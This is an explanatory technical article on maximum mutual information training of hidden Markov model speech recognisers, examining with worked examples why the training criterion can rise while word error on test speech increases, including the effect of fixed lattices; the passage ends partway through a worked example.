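# Why a training criterion can keep rising while test performance falls: maximum mutual information training of speech recognisers

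## How a speech recogniser is trained, and the puzzle

Automatic speech recognition turns recorded speech into written words. Engineers set up a mathematical model with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and an algorithm adjusts them using recordings that people have transcribed, so nobody has to program the sound of each vowel and consonant by hand. Each round of adjustment should raise the training criterion, a number computed on these recordings. The engineers' goal is for the recogniser to get fewer words wrong on new speech, and errors usually fall as the criterion rises. Under maximum mutual information (MMI) training, a widely used method, errors fall for a while but then increase, even though the criterion keeps rising.

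Engineers first met this behaviour in recognisers based on hidden Markov models (HMMs). Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Automatic Speech Recognition*, trace the first uses of these models for speech to two laboratories around 1972 and their dominance to the 1990s. By 2012, systems that took their sound scores from a neural network had overtaken the older systems. Much of this engineering is now history, but the older systems are simple enough to analyse part by part, so they are useful for studying why a criterion can rise while the performance it stands for falls.

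### From sound to words

A recogniser first divides the sound into overlapping frames, each about 25 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds after the previous one. It reduces each frame to about 40 numbers, which describe how energy is spread across low and high frequencies and how that spread is changing. These figures, and most of the description that follows, come from a review, *The Application of Hidden Markov Models in Speech Recognition* (Gales and Young, 2007).

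A pronunciation dictionary spells out each word in phones, the basic sounds of the language. English has about 40; "bat" has three, /b/, /ae/ and /t/. Each phone has its own small model, typically with three states that correspond roughly to its beginning, middle and end. A phone's sound depends on its neighbours (the "oo" of "mood" differs from the "oo" of "cool"), so practical systems use a separate model for each phone between each pair of neighbours, then pool similar states. A large system has between 1,000 and 10,000 distinct states.

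The HMM treats speech as if a simple random process had produced it. The process is always in one of a set of states. Every 10 milliseconds it stays where it is or moves on, with fixed probabilities, and the state it occupies emits one frame, drawn at random from that state's output distribution. In the simplest systems this distribution is a Gaussian, or bell curve, for each number in the frame, with a mean for the typical value and a variance for the spread around it. The model is called "hidden" because the frames are available to the recogniser but the states are not. The recogniser used in the experiments in *Approximations to the MMI criterion and their effect on lattice-based MMI* (Wegmann, 2010) is deliberately small, with 1,500 states, one Gaussian per state and 39 numbers per frame. It still has 117,000 parameters, because each state needs a mean and a variance for each of the 39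 numbers.

For a proposed transcription w, the dictionary and the phone models together give a chain of states. The probability of frames y₁, y₂, … along one particular path s₁, s₂, … through that chain is a product over time:

p(y, s | w) = ∏ₜ a(sₜ₋₁, sₜ) · b(yₜ | sₜ)

Here a is the probability of moving from one state to the next, and b is the height of the state's Gaussian at the observed frame. Summing over all the paths that fit the transcription, that is, all the ways of aligning its sounds in time, gives the acoustic likelihood p(y | w). This part of the recogniser is the acoustic model.

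The product assumes that, given the states, each frame is independent of every other frame. This is a strong simplification, because frames in real speech are far from independent. For example, the tenth frame of a long vowel is almost a copy of the ninth.

Sound alone does not determine which words someone spoke, so the recogniser also uses a language model, which gives P(w), the probability of the word sequence before any sound is heard. This is usually an N-gram model, in which the probability of each word depends only on the previous one to three words. Engineers estimate these probabilities by counting word sequences in large bodies of text. By Bayes' rule, the most probable transcription given the sound is the one with the largest product p(y | w) · P(w). There are too many possible sentences to try them all, so the recogniser searches using dynamic programming. At each frame, it keeps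 only the best-scoring path to each state and drops paths that score far below the best.

Many speech recognisers save their best transcription and other plausible ones in a lattice, a graph whose nodes are points in time and whose arcs are words with their scores. Each path from start to finish is one transcription. Lattices are compact because alternatives at different places in a sentence combine. For example, ten places with two candidate words each take 20 arcs and hold 1,024 transcriptions.

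One more dial matters a good deal later on. In practice a recogniser does not maximise the plain product. It maximises

log p(y | w) + κ · log P(w)

where κ, the language model scale, is a constant that engineers find by trial. Gales and Young put it between 8 and 20 in typical systems. If the acoustic model were right, κ should be 1, as Wegmann and Gillick (2010), in *Why has (reasonably accurate) Automatic Speech Recognition been so hard to achieve?*, point out; they relate its size to how much one distrusts the acoustic model. The false independence assumption is the main suspect. Suppose each frame of a vowel favours one word over another by two to one, and the vowel lasts ten frames. The model multiplies and arrives at odds of 1,024 to one. If the ten frames are near-copies, the real evidence is not much better than two to one. Setting κ to 16 ranks transcriptions exactly as raising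 the acoustic likelihood to the power 1/16 would, and that shrinks 1,024 to one down to about 1.5 to one. This is a crude repair. It applies the same discount to a long steady vowel and to a brief consonant, which presumably need different ones.

### Counting the errors

The standard measure of a recogniser is its word error rate (WER), the number of words it substitutes, inserts or deletes divided by the number of words spoken. These errors are counted by aligning its output with a correct transcription, using as few edits as possible. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from a telephone call in which the speaker says "left the portable phone upstairs" and the recogniser returns "love to portable form of stores". That part contains four substitutions and one insertion. The whole 13-word utterance has six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion, so the WER is 10/13, or 76.9%. Because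 insertions count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%. All words have equal weight, so an error on "the" counts as much as an error on "upstairs".

### Maximum likelihood and the seed model

The classical way to set the parameters is maximum likelihood, which chooses the values that make the recorded sounds most probable given their correct transcriptions. The training criterion is the sum of log p(y | w) over the training utterances, where y is the recorded sound and w is its correct transcription.

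If one knew which state had produced each frame, this would be easy. The best mean for a state would be the average of its frames, and the best variance would be their spread. The states are hidden, so the Baum-Welch algorithm alternates between two steps. With the current parameters it computes γⱼ(t), the probability that state j produced frame t, taking all paths through the correct transcription into account. Then it recomputes each mean as a weighted average,

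new mean of state j = Σₜ γⱼ(t) yₜ / Σₜ γⱼ(t)

and each variance likewise. New parameters give new probabilities γ, and the cycle repeats.

The likelihood cannot fall from one iteration to the next, and the reason is worth having in hand, because MMI training lacks this simple guarantee. Write λ for the current parameters and q(s) for the probability that the current model assigns to path s, given the frames and the transcription. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so for any other parameters λ′

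log p(y | w; λ′) ≥ Σₛ q(s) · log [ p(y, s | w; λ′) / q(s) ]

and at λ′ = λ the two sides are equal. Baum-Welch picks the λ′ that makes the right-hand side as large as possible. The right-hand side therefore rises or stays put, and the left-hand side, which never lies below it, finishes no lower than it started. Repeated iterations climb towards a local maximum, though not necessarily the best one there is.

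None of this guarantees anything about word errors, but maximum likelihood training behaves well in practice. When Wegmann ran Baum-Welch far longer than usual, the likelihood levelled off and the test error settled, with only small fluctuations. The method's weakness is that it uses only the correct transcription and does not take into account whether a wrong one scores higher.

Maximum mutual information (MMI) training raises the probability of the correct transcription given the sound, in competition with all the others. It starts from a finished maximum likelihood model, the seed model. Finding the competing transcriptions means recognising the whole training set, which takes a lot of computation to repeat at every iteration. So the usual practice is to run the seed model over the training recordings once, store the resulting lattices of alternative transcriptions with the start and end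 times of each phone, and reuse them throughout training. Training then raises the criterion computed over only these stored alternatives.

### Training, validation and test data

Engineers use three sets of recordings. They fit the recogniser's parameters to the training data, and use separate validation data for choices such as when to stop training. The test data are only for the final measurement, because a system tuned on its test data will look better than it is.

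The choice of when to stop training hardly matters with maximum likelihood, but it matters a lot with MMI, and the criterion doesn't help engineers make it. Wegmann complains that they therefore have to rely on a validation set, which raises the difficult question of what an adequate one would be and makes it hard to automate the production of acoustic models with MMI.

### The puzzle

According to Wegmann, nearly all the literature on MMI contains some version of the same plot, which shows two curves over perhaps twenty iterations of training. The MMI criterion on the training data climbs steadily, while the word error rate on independent test speech drops, flattens out, and then begins to rise slowly. If training continues for many more iterations, test performance collapses even though the criterion is still rising.

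The early drop in error rate is valuable. Wegmann reports that MMI usually improves recognition accuracy by 10 to 20% over maximum likelihood, on tasks and models of every size, so giving it up was never an attractive answer. The puzzle is why the MMI criterion, which was designed to track recognition accuracy more closely than likelihood does, tracks it for only a dozen or so iterations.

### Four explanations

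The usual explanation is overfitting, which the field calls "over-training". The parameters come to fit accidents of the training sample, such as the habits of its speakers, and the model recognises new speech less well as a result. If so, more training data should weaken the effect.

Wegmann suspects that the approximation is the cause. The stored lattices contain the transcriptions and timings that were plausible under the *seed* model, and each iteration moves the parameters further from the seed. Eventually the updated model gives high scores to transcriptions that are not in the lattices, and a criterion computed over the lattices cannot take them into account.

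Even in its exact form, the MMI criterion applies to whole transcriptions and does not distinguish a competitor with one wrong word from one with ten. Training can raise it by increasing the probability of transcriptions that are already correct, while removing no errors or even adding a few elsewhere. Minimum phone error (MPE) training, which grew out of this concern, raises the expected number of correctly recognised speech sounds. Gales and Young cite a comparison on read newspaper text in which MPE outperformed MMI. That result is more relevant to how low the error gets than to why it later climbs.

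The last possible cause is the model. If speech came from an HMM and training data were plentiful, no other method should yield more accurate parameters on average than maximum likelihood. MMI gives better recognition, so it presumably compensates for something false in the model. Wegmann and Gillick suspect wrongly scaled acoustic scores, like those of the ten-frame vowel above. MMI doesn't change the independence assumption. It can only adjust means and variances until the scores balance better, and as it does so, the parameters may describe the sounds less and less well.

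### What each predicts for the training data

Test error rises under all four accounts, so we cannot use the test curve to tell them apart. Error on the training recordings can be more useful if measured carefully. One way to measure it is a full decode, which searches freely over transcriptions, as the recogniser does on new speech. The other is to take the best-scoring path through the stored lattices, which limits the recogniser to the options that training used.

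| Explanation | Training error, full decode | Training error, stored lattices |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Keeps falling, or at least stays low, while test error climbs | Keeps falling |
| Approximation no longer valid | Turns upwards along with test error | Keeps falling |
| Criterion does not count errors | May stall or climb, even with fresh lattices | May stall or climb |
| Wrong model assumptions | Falls as training compensates; no climb predicted from this cause alone | Falls as training compensates |

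The two explanations that differ most sharply are overfitting and the failing approximation. A recogniser that has only overfitted its training sample should still do well on that sample when it searches freely. If it does badly there too, the cause must include something other than a failure to generalise. Only the direction of the curves matters in this comparison, because Wegmann decodes his training speech with a weaker language model than his test speech, so the two error levels can't be compared directly.

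The prediction is looser for a criterion that does not count errors. If the criterion and the recogniser use the same probabilities and the same alternatives, a model that gives every correct transcription more than half of the probability makes no errors on the training data. Errors can therefore rise for this reason only while the criterion is well below its maximum. Real recordings are a poor way to test the effect of wrong model assumptions, because the assumptions are false for both training and test speech. Artificial speech generated from the model itself is a better test, because it satisfies the assumptions by construction.

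An approximation that is no longer valid and a criterion that ignores the number of errors are both cases of objective mismatch, in which the computed number rewards something other than the desired performance. More data may not fix this. Overfitting is a different problem with a different remedy, so the diagnosis matters in practice.

More than one cause may be at work, though. Wrongly scaled scores might drive the parameters away from the seed, and that distance might then ruin the approximation. In the same iteration, a recogniser can overfit its training speakers and move too far from the seed for its lattices to remain accurate. If fresh lattices stopped the rise in test error, that would show that the old lattices were necessary for the rise. It would not show how much lower the error could have gone with more speakers, a criterion closer to word errors, or a better model of speech.

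## What the maximum mutual information criterion rewards

For training utterances r = 1, 2, …, with sound yᵣ and correct transcription wᵣ, the MMI criterion is

F = Σᵣ log [ p(yᵣ | wᵣ)^(1/κ) · P(wᵣ) / Σᵥ p(yᵣ | v)^(1/κ) · P(v) ]

Here v runs over all the word sequences the recogniser could return, including the correct one (in practice, over those in a stored lattice). The numerator is the score of the correct transcription, and the denominator is the summed score of all the sequences considered. The fraction is the posterior probability of the correct transcription, which lies between 0 and 1, so F cannot rise above zero.

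The language model scale κ is applied here by raising the acoustic likelihood to the power 1/κ, instead of raising the language model probability to the power κ. Both methods rank the transcriptions the same way, but they give them different shares of the sum in the denominator. Suppose the correct transcription leads its closest rival by 32 in log acoustic score, and the language model favours neither. Without the exponent, the rival's share of the denominator is about one part in 80 trillion, so it has almost no effect on training. With κ = 16, the lead shrinks to 2 and the rival's share is 12%. Woodland and Povey explain in *Large Scale MMIE Training for Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition* that scaling down the acoustic scores leaves several transcriptions with similar weight, whereas scaling up the language model lets one dominate.

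The name comes from information theory, where the mutual information between words w and sounds y is the average of log P(w | y) − log P(w), or how much the sound adds to the log probability of the words. If a word has probability 1/1,000 before the sound and 1/2 after it, the difference is log 500, about nine bits. Engineers nearly always hold the language model fixed during this training, so P(w) cannot change and training can raise the criterion only by raising the posterior, P(w | y). Statisticians already knew this procedure as conditional maximum likelihood, and the survey *Discriminative training of HMMs for automatic speech recognition* (Jiang, 2010) treats the two as one method.

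Bahl, Brown and colleagues at IBM (1986) applied the maximum mutual information (MMI) criterion to speech in *Maximum mutual information estimation of hidden Markov model parameters for speech recognition*, which they presented at a conference in Tokyo. Their recogniser handled isolated words from a single speaker, with a vocabulary of 2,000 words. Macherey (2010) reports in *Discriminative Training and Acoustic Modeling for Automatic Speech Recognition* that it made 18% fewer errors with MMI training than with maximum likelihood training.

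### When it should beat maximum likelihood

Nádas, another IBM researcher, had already compared the two kinds of training in *A decision theorectic formulation of a training problem in speech recognition* (1983) and shown that maximum likelihood is the better choice under certain assumptions. Macherey lists these as a correct model, plenty of data and a mathematically well-behaved family of models.

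A line of algebra shows why so much depends on the model being right. Leaving κ aside,

log p(y, w) = log P(w | y) + log p(y)

With a fixed language model, maximum likelihood raises the left-hand side. MMI raises only the first term on the right. It ignores the second, which measures how well the model predicts the sound without the transcript. Ignoring this term makes the estimates less precise if the model family is correct, because the term carries useful evidence about the parameters. If the family is wrong, including the term shifts the parameters towards describing sounds in general, which may make the model worse at telling words apart.

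Jiang credits Brown's 1987 thesis and the Tokyo paper with the first results in which MMI made fewer errors. Jiang also credits a 1988 paper by Nádas and colleagues with a proof that MMI is superior when the modelling assumptions are false, as they are in every real recogniser. However, with unlimited data, MMI finds the model in the family with the highest average log posterior, which need not be the one that makes the fewest errors.

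Macherey illustrates the point with two classes of artificial data, 1,000 points from each, drawn from tilted Gaussian clouds in the plane. Maximum likelihood does well when the model may tilt its Gaussians too. When the model must ignore the correlation between the two coordinates, maximum likelihood puts 20 points in the wrong class. MMI, under the same restriction, finds parameters that separate the classes properly again. In one version Macherey freezes the variances so that only the means can move, and MMI then shifts the means away from the actual centres of the data. The model describes both classes less accurately and classifies them better. (Macherey counts errors on the training points, so the example does not address generalisation.)

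### Only the ratio counts

If every transcription's score for an utterance changes by the same factor, F does not change. F can rise even when every score falls, as long as the rivals' scores fall more. Woodland and Povey's description of MMI as maximising the numerator while minimising the denominator is therefore natural but slightly too strong, since the numerator does not have to rise. For example, if an utterance has one rival transcription and the scaled log scores are −100 for the correct transcription and −101 for the rival, the posterior of the correct one is 0.73. If training changes the scores to −110 and −115, both transcriptions fit the sound much worse, but the posterior rises to 0.993.

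The gradient of the criterion, which gives the direction of steepest increase, shows where such changes come from. For one transcription, the derivative of log p(y | w) with respect to the mean μⱼ of state j adds up (yₜ − μⱼ)/σⱼ² over the frames, each weighted by the probability γⱼ(t) that state j produced frame t. For the logarithm of the denominator, the derivative is an average of such sums over all transcriptions, weighted by their posteriors. Subtracting one from the other gives, for each utterance,

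∂F/∂μⱼ = (1/κ) · Σₜ [ γⱼ^num(t) − γⱼ^den(t) ] · (yₜ − μⱼ) / σⱼ²

The two γ terms are called occupancies. The numerator occupancy is the probability that the state produced the frame, given the correct transcription. The denominator occupancy is the same probability without assuming any particular transcription.

Suppose the speaker says "bat" and the only likely alternative is "bad". The states for /b/ and /ae/ occur in both words at nearly the same times, so their numerator and denominator occupancies nearly cancel and these frames have almost no effect. (In systems that model each phone in its context, the vowel frames would have some effect.) In the last frames, the states of /t/ have a higher numerator than denominator occupancy, so their means move towards the sound. The states of /d/ have only denominator occupancy, so their means move away from it, which does not happen in maximum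 likelihood training. Once "bat" has nearly all the posterior probability, the two occupancies are nearly equal in every frame and the utterance contributes almost nothing to training.

### The extended Baum-Welch update

Ordinary Baum-Welch cannot maximise F. It relies on a lower bound for a log likelihood, and the logarithm of the denominator enters F with a minus sign, which turns its lower bound into an upper one. The usual replacement, extended Baum-Welch, resembles the original with a subtraction and a stabilising constant. For one Gaussian, let N be its total occupancy over the training data, S the occupancy-weighted sum of the frames and Q the weighted sum of their squares, each in a numerator and a denominator version. Then

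new μ = (S_num − S_den + D·μ) / (N_num − N_den + D)

new σ² = (Q_num − Q_den + D·(σ² + μ²)) / (N_num − N_den + D) − (new μ)²

The constant D acts like D imaginary frames whose distribution matches the current Gaussian exactly. A larger D makes the Gaussian change less in each update.

An invented example shows why it needs them. A Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 1. Its numerator occupancy is 100 frames, with an average of 0.2 (S = 20, Q = 110), and its denominator occupancy is 90 frames, with an average of −0.1 (S = −9, Q = 95).

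| D | New mean | New variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.90 | −6.91 |
| 33 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 90 | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| 180 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

Without D, the mean lands far outside the data and the variance is negative, which is meaningless. With D = 1,000, the mean and variance barely change. Povey and Woodland's *Minimum Phone Error and I-Smoothing for Improved Discriminative Training* gives the common recipe, which sets D separately for each Gaussian. D is the larger of two numbers: twice the smallest D that keeps the variances positive, and the denominator occupancy times a constant E, usually 1 or 2. In the example, the smallest admissible D is about 16.6, so the first number is about 33. With E = 1 the second number is 90, so D is 90. E therefore controls the speed of the updates, and doubling it here roughly halves the step.

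The theory of whether F rises at every iteration began with *An Inequality with Applications to Statistical Estimation for Probabilistic Functions* (Baum and Eagon, 1967), which gave an update that raises certain polynomials in variables that are probabilities. The likelihood of a model whose outputs are discrete symbols is such a polynomial. The MMI criterion is the logarithm of a ratio of two polynomials, Q/R, and *An inequality for rational functions with applications to some statistical estimation problems* (Gopalakrishnan, Kanevsky and colleagues, 1991) extended the result to ratios.

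Let c be the ratio's value at the current parameters λ, and consider the difference Q(λ′) − c·R(λ′) for new parameters λ′. The difference is zero at λ′ = λ, and the ratio exceeds c wherever the difference is positive. The difference is also a polynomial, so one can apply the older method after adding a constant large enough to outweigh its negative coefficients. D corresponds to that constant.

This proof covers discrete outputs, while most recognisers of the period used Gaussians. Zheng, Butzberger and colleagues (2001) point out in *Improved Maximum Mutual Information Estimation Training of Continuous Density HMMs* that extended Baum-Welch could be applied to Gaussians only through approximations. Later proofs established that some finite D also guarantees that the criterion rises for Gaussians, but they don't give a tight value for D. Macherey adds that the values known to be safe are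 usually too large to be practical. Engineers gave up the guarantee to make training faster.

Heigold, Ney and Schlüter (2013), in *Investigations on an EM-Style Optimization Algorithm for Discriminative Training of HMMs*, note that the constants used in practice keep the Gaussians well defined, but that this does not imply that the criterion rises. On spoken strings of German digits, they found that the criterion did not rise steadily under extended Baum-Welch. They also built an alternative that guarantees improvement and has no step sizes to tune. It improved the criterion at every iteration and converged to the same word error rate as the other methods, but took 1,000 times as much computing.

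So a fall in F during MMI training would not be very surprising. The puzzle is why test performance falls in runs where F rises. In those runs the optimiser is successfully increasing the criterion, and a better optimiser would presumably reach parameters with poor test performance sooner.

### More errors at a higher score

The criterion sums the log posteriors of the correct transcriptions, so a large gain on one utterance can outweigh small losses on several others. If each utterance has only one rival transcription, the recogniser is right whenever the correct transcription has a posterior above 0.5.

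| | Posterior before | Posterior after |
|---|---|---|
| Utterance 1 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Utterance 2 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Utterance 3 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Sum of logarithms (F) | −1.71 | −1.48 |
| Errors | 0 | 2 |

Utterance 1 was already recognised correctly, so the whole gain in F came from making a correct decision more certain. The same trade-off can occur in a real model because utterances share Gaussians. Moving the mean of /t/ to improve one sentence's score changes the score of every other sentence with a /t/ in it.

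F and the number of errors can diverge only so far. A misrecognised utterance has a posterior of at most 0.5, so it lowers F by at least log 2, or 0.69. The number of wrong utterances therefore cannot exceed −F/0.69, provided that the criterion and the recogniser use the same scores and the same alternatives. In the example, this bound falls from 2.5 before training to 2.1 after, so it allows two errors in both cases. F guarantees zero errors only if it rises above −0.69 for the entire training set, which is very hard to achieve with thousands of utterances.

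The logarithm also gives a lot of weight to utterances whose correct transcription has a very low posterior. Raising one such posterior from one in a million to one in a thousand adds 6.9 to F, but the utterance is still misrecognised. Raising the posteriors of ten borderline utterances from 0.5 to nearly 1 adds the same amount. Macherey warns that MMI can concentrate on such outliers. Some of them will be recordings with a faulty transcription, which should have a low probability.

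### Criteria closer to the error count

The error count gives an optimiser no useful gradient, because it stays constant as the parameters change and then jumps when a competing transcription scores higher than the correct one. Two well-known criteria use smoothed versions of the count.

Minimum classification error training came out of Bell Labs in the early 1990s. For each utterance it takes d, the log of the rivals' summed score minus the log score of the correct transcription, so that d is negative when the correct one is ahead of all its rivals together. It then passes d through an S-shaped curve,

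smoothed error = 1 / (1 + e^(−ρd))

and training lowers the sum over all utterances. The slope ρ sets how closely the curve resembles a sudden step from 0 to 1. Hopeless utterances lie on the flat part of the curve and have little influence, and so do very safe ones. Training concentrates on utterances near the decision boundary.

Even this criterion can improve under the change in the three-utterance example. With ρ = 1, the smoothed error is one minus the posterior, and its total falls from 1.30 to 1.05 while the actual number of errors rises from zero to two. With ρ = 3 the total rises from 0.94 to 1.12, and with ρ = 10 it rises from 0.25 to 1.38. A larger ρ makes the curve steeper, so the smoothed error follows the actual errors more closely, but fewer utterances lie on the part of the curve where a small change in the parameters noticeably changes the smoothed error.

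Like MMI, minimum classification error in its usual form works on whole sentences. Povey and Woodland object that the weight of each frame then depends on how someone happened to cut the recordings into utterances. Their alternative, minimum phone error (MPE), raises

F_MPE = Σᵣ Σᵥ P(v | yᵣ) · A(v, wᵣ)

where P(v | yᵣ) is the posterior with scaled scores, as in MMI, and A is the number of phones in transcription v that are right, less a penalty for insertions. (A sister criterion, minimum word error, does the same with words.) The sum over v is the expected accuracy if one drew a transcription at random according to its posterior.

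Computing A exactly would mean aligning every transcription in the lattice with the correct one, so Povey and Woodland approximate it locally. A phone in v that overlaps a fraction e of a phone in the correct transcription scores −1 + 2e if the two are the same and −1 + e if they differ. A full match scores 1, a full substitution 0 and a pure insertion −1. In training, each phone in the lattice then gains probability if the transcriptions that contain it are more accurate than the lattice average, and loses it if they are less. Raising the probability of a partly wrong transcription can therefore improve the criterion, which never happens under MMI.

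In the three-utterance example, if the rival of utterance 1 has one wrong phone and the other two rivals have five each, the expected number of wrong phones rises from 4.90 to 5.21, so the change that improves the MMI criterion worsens the MPE criterion. If all three rivals have one wrong phone, the expected number falls from 1.30 to 1.05, and both criteria improve. The expected number becomes a true count only in the limit, as all the log scores are multiplied by an ever larger factor and the highest-scoring transcription gets all the probability. MPE is closer to the error rate than MMI is, but it is still a smooth approximation computed on training data.

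### When the best parameters are infinite

If the model can recognise every training utterance correctly, the MMI criterion F may have no maximum at any finite parameter values, which matters for long training runs.

A model with a single number shows this. Let two words, "yes" and "no", each produce one measurement x, with Gaussians of variance 1 centred at m and −m and equal prior probabilities. The training data are a "yes" at x = 1 and a "no" at x = −1. Maximum likelihood puts the centres on the data, at m = 1. The posterior of "yes" works out as 1/(1 + e^(−2mx)), so

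F = −2 · log(1 + e^(−2m))

which is −0.25 at m = 1 and −0.005 at m = 3, and goes on rising towards zero without ever reaching it. MMI pushes the centres apart for ever, long after both answers are right and the Gaussians have lost touch with the sounds they are supposed to describe.

A new "yes" in the test data might fall at x = −0.2. The boundary between the words is at zero for every m, so the model always gets this example wrong. But the loss on it (the negative log posterior of the right answer) grows from 0.91 at m = 1 to 1.46 at m = 3 and 4.02 at m = 10.

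The posterior in this toy example is an instance of logistic regression, a standard classifier that multiplies its inputs by weights and turns the total into a probability. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied the general case in which some setting of the weights classifies all the training data correctly, in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. Doubling such weights makes every correct answer more certain, so the loss can always fall further and the weights grow without limit.

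Their main result is that under gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step down the slope of the loss, the weights after t steps are roughly ŵ · log t. The weights therefore grow in the direction of ŵ, the vector that gives the boundary with the largest margin, that is, the greatest distance to the nearest training point. This happens because a point's influence on the next step shrinks exponentially as it moves further onto the right side of the boundary. Eventually only the closest points matter, and training moves the boundary away from them.

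The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the direction typically approaches its limit only as 1/log t, so halving the remaining error in the direction requires squaring the number of steps. The boundary can therefore keep improving long after the training loss has become negligible. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes that standard theory links a large margin to good accuracy on new data.

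The loss on held-out data can then rise even as accuracy improves. If the final boundary misclassifies even one held-out point, the loss on that point grows with the length of the weights, as log t, and eventually outweighs the reductions in loss on the other points. Meanwhile the boundary may still be turning towards a better position, so that the number of errors falls. Soudry and colleagues saw both trends when they trained a neural network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories.

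| Passes through the data | 50 | 200 | 400 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of weights | 13.6 | 19.6 | 20.3 | 25.9 | 27.5 |
| Training loss | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.00003 |
| Training error | 4% | 0.6% | 0.07% | 0% | 0% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1.01 | 1.18 |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 11.1% | 9.1% | 8.92% | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell by over a quarter. The run is weaker evidence that accuracy keeps improving after a perfect fit, because nearly all of the improvement came while the network was still making some training errors. Between 2,000 and 4,000 passes, the validation error hardly changed. The theorem is about linear classifiers. Lyu and Li extended it in 2020 to a class of deep networks. *Position* (2026) recounts that they also saw margins grow during training on small image collections.

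The speech puzzle involves a different effect from the photograph experiment, where the held-out loss gets worse but the held-out errors do not. In MMI training the word errors increase, and growing confidence cannot cause this if the ranking of the transcriptions stays the same. Extended Baum-Welch is also not guaranteed to lead to a large margin. Soudry and colleagues found that Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes, settles on a different boundary.

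If the model can score the correct transcription above every rival in the denominator, F can keep rising as means move away from the data or variances shrink, and the criterion has no term that keeps the parameters near the seed model. Outscoring every rival is easier when the denominator includes only those in a stored lattice, because there are fewer of them. A model can rarely do so throughout a large collection of real speech. F may then have a maximum at finite parameter values, but these can still be far from the seed model's.

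## What is lost when the alternatives are fixed in advance

The denominator of the MMI criterion is a sum over every word sequence the recogniser could return. With a vocabulary of 5,000 words, there are about 10³⁷ sequences of ten words. Nobody has to list them, because many sequences share parts and dynamic programming handles each shared part once. But the program needs a separate copy of each word for every context that changes its score: the preceding words for the language model, and the neighbouring phones for the acoustic model. Woodland and Povey, in *Large Scale Discriminative Training for Speech Recognition*, consider an exact calculation at every iteration viable for small vocabularies and too expensive for large ones. (Later systems can do without lattices. *Comparison of Lattice-Free and Lattice-Based* (2019) describes a full summation on a graphics processor with a very simple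 language model.)

Some early work limited the sum to an N-best list, the N highest-scoring transcriptions of each utterance. This works badly for long sentences. If a sentence has 20 places where either of two words is plausible, it has about a million possible versions, and a list of 1,000 holds about a thousandth of them. A lattice can hold all of them. In *MMIE Training of Large Vocabulary Recognition Systems* (1997), Valtchev and colleagues used lattices to train recognisers on up to 66 hours of read newspaper text.

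### Building the lattices

In Woodland and Povey's version, the seed model usually builds the word lattices with a bigram language model, in which each word's probability depends only on the word before it. The program then finds the best alignment of each word's phones with the sound and stores the phones' start and end times, called phone marks. If the correct transcription is missing from a lattice, it has to be added, because otherwise its "posterior" could exceed 1.

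On a 550 MHz Pentium III, the word lattices took about five hours of computing per hour of speech, the phone marks two more, and each training iteration about one. For the largest training set, 265 hours, the lattices and phone marks would have taken one such machine 77 days, and each iteration 11. Rebuilding the marked lattices before every iteration would have made each iteration take eight times as long.

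Using stored lattices restricts the criterion in two ways. Let V be the set of transcriptions in an utterance's lattice. Following Wegmann, it is roughly

V = { v : P(v | y) ≥ ε under the seed model }, plus the correct transcription w

where ε is a small threshold. Training sums over V and leaves out everything else.

The phone marks also restrict the timing. Training replaces the acoustic likelihood p(y | v) with

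g(y | v) = Σ p(y, s | v), summed over the paths s in R(v)

where R(v) contains only the paths whose phones start and end at the stored times. The approximate criterion for one utterance is then

log [ g(y | w)^(1/κ) · P(w) / Σ g(y | v)^(1/κ) · P(v) ], with the sum over v in V

The parameters inside g change at every iteration, while V and R(v) remain as the seed model left them.

Phone marks exclude a large share of the paths. If two phones of three states each together last 20 frames, and every state must last at least one frame, there are 11,628 possible paths. Fixing the boundary between the phones at frame 10 leaves 1,296, or 11%. This does little harm at the seed model, because the marks come from the best alignment and the excluded paths tend to be less probable. The exponent also reduces the effect. With κ = 16, halving a transcription's likelihood lowers its scaled log score by only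 0.04, and if the likelihoods of the competing transcriptions are also halved, the ratio doesn't change.

Wegmann therefore treats the approximation as practically exact at the seed if V and R are large enough. But the search that builds the lattice is also approximate, so it can miss a transcription that would have passed the threshold.

### The missing mass

Leave the phone marks aside for a moment. For one utterance, let N be the score of the correct transcription, D the summed score of everything in the lattice (including N), and M the missing mass, the summed score of everything outside it. The true posterior is N/(D + M), and the approximate one is N/D. The approximate log posterior exceeds the true one by

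log(N/D) − log(N/(D + M)) = log(1 + M/D)

No score is negative, so this error cannot be negative. The approximate criterion is therefore at least as high as the true one for every utterance, and so for the whole training set. The error is 0.01 when M is 1% of D and 0.69 when M equals D.

The approximate criterion overestimates the true one, so raising it does not guarantee that the true criterion rises, whereas the guarantee behind Baum-Welch comes from raising a lower bound. The true criterion rises only if the approximate one increases by more than the error does. Because the approximate criterion depends only on N and D, it can approach its maximum of zero whatever happens to M.

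The gradient has the same gap. For any parameter θ, let m = M/(D + M) be the share of the full denominator that lies outside the lattice. The gradient of the true log posterior is

∂ log N/∂θ − (1 − m) · ∂ log D/∂θ − m · ∂ log M/∂θ

Training uses

∂ log N/∂θ − ∂ log D/∂θ

which contains no term for what lies outside the lattice. While m is close to zero, the two expressions nearly agree. As m grows, the true gradient puts more and more weight on lowering M, and the one that training uses puts none on it.

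Suppose again that the speaker says "bat", that "bad" is in the lattice, and that the search dropped "back". As before, the update moves the means of /d/ away from the sound. But the states of /k/ have no denominator occupancy, so if other recordings move the means of /k/ towards this speaker's /t/, this recording does not move them back.

### A worked example

Suppose an utterance has only three possible transcriptions. A is correct, B is a rival in the lattice, and C is a rival left out of the lattice because its score under the seed model was too low. The scores are invented, and they include the language model's contribution and the exponent 1/κ.

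| | Seed model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Score of A (correct, stored) | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Score of B (wrong, stored) | 0.49 | 0.001 |
| Score of C (wrong, not stored) | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Approximate posterior of A | 0.505 | 0.98 |
| True posterior of A | 0.50 | 0.33 |
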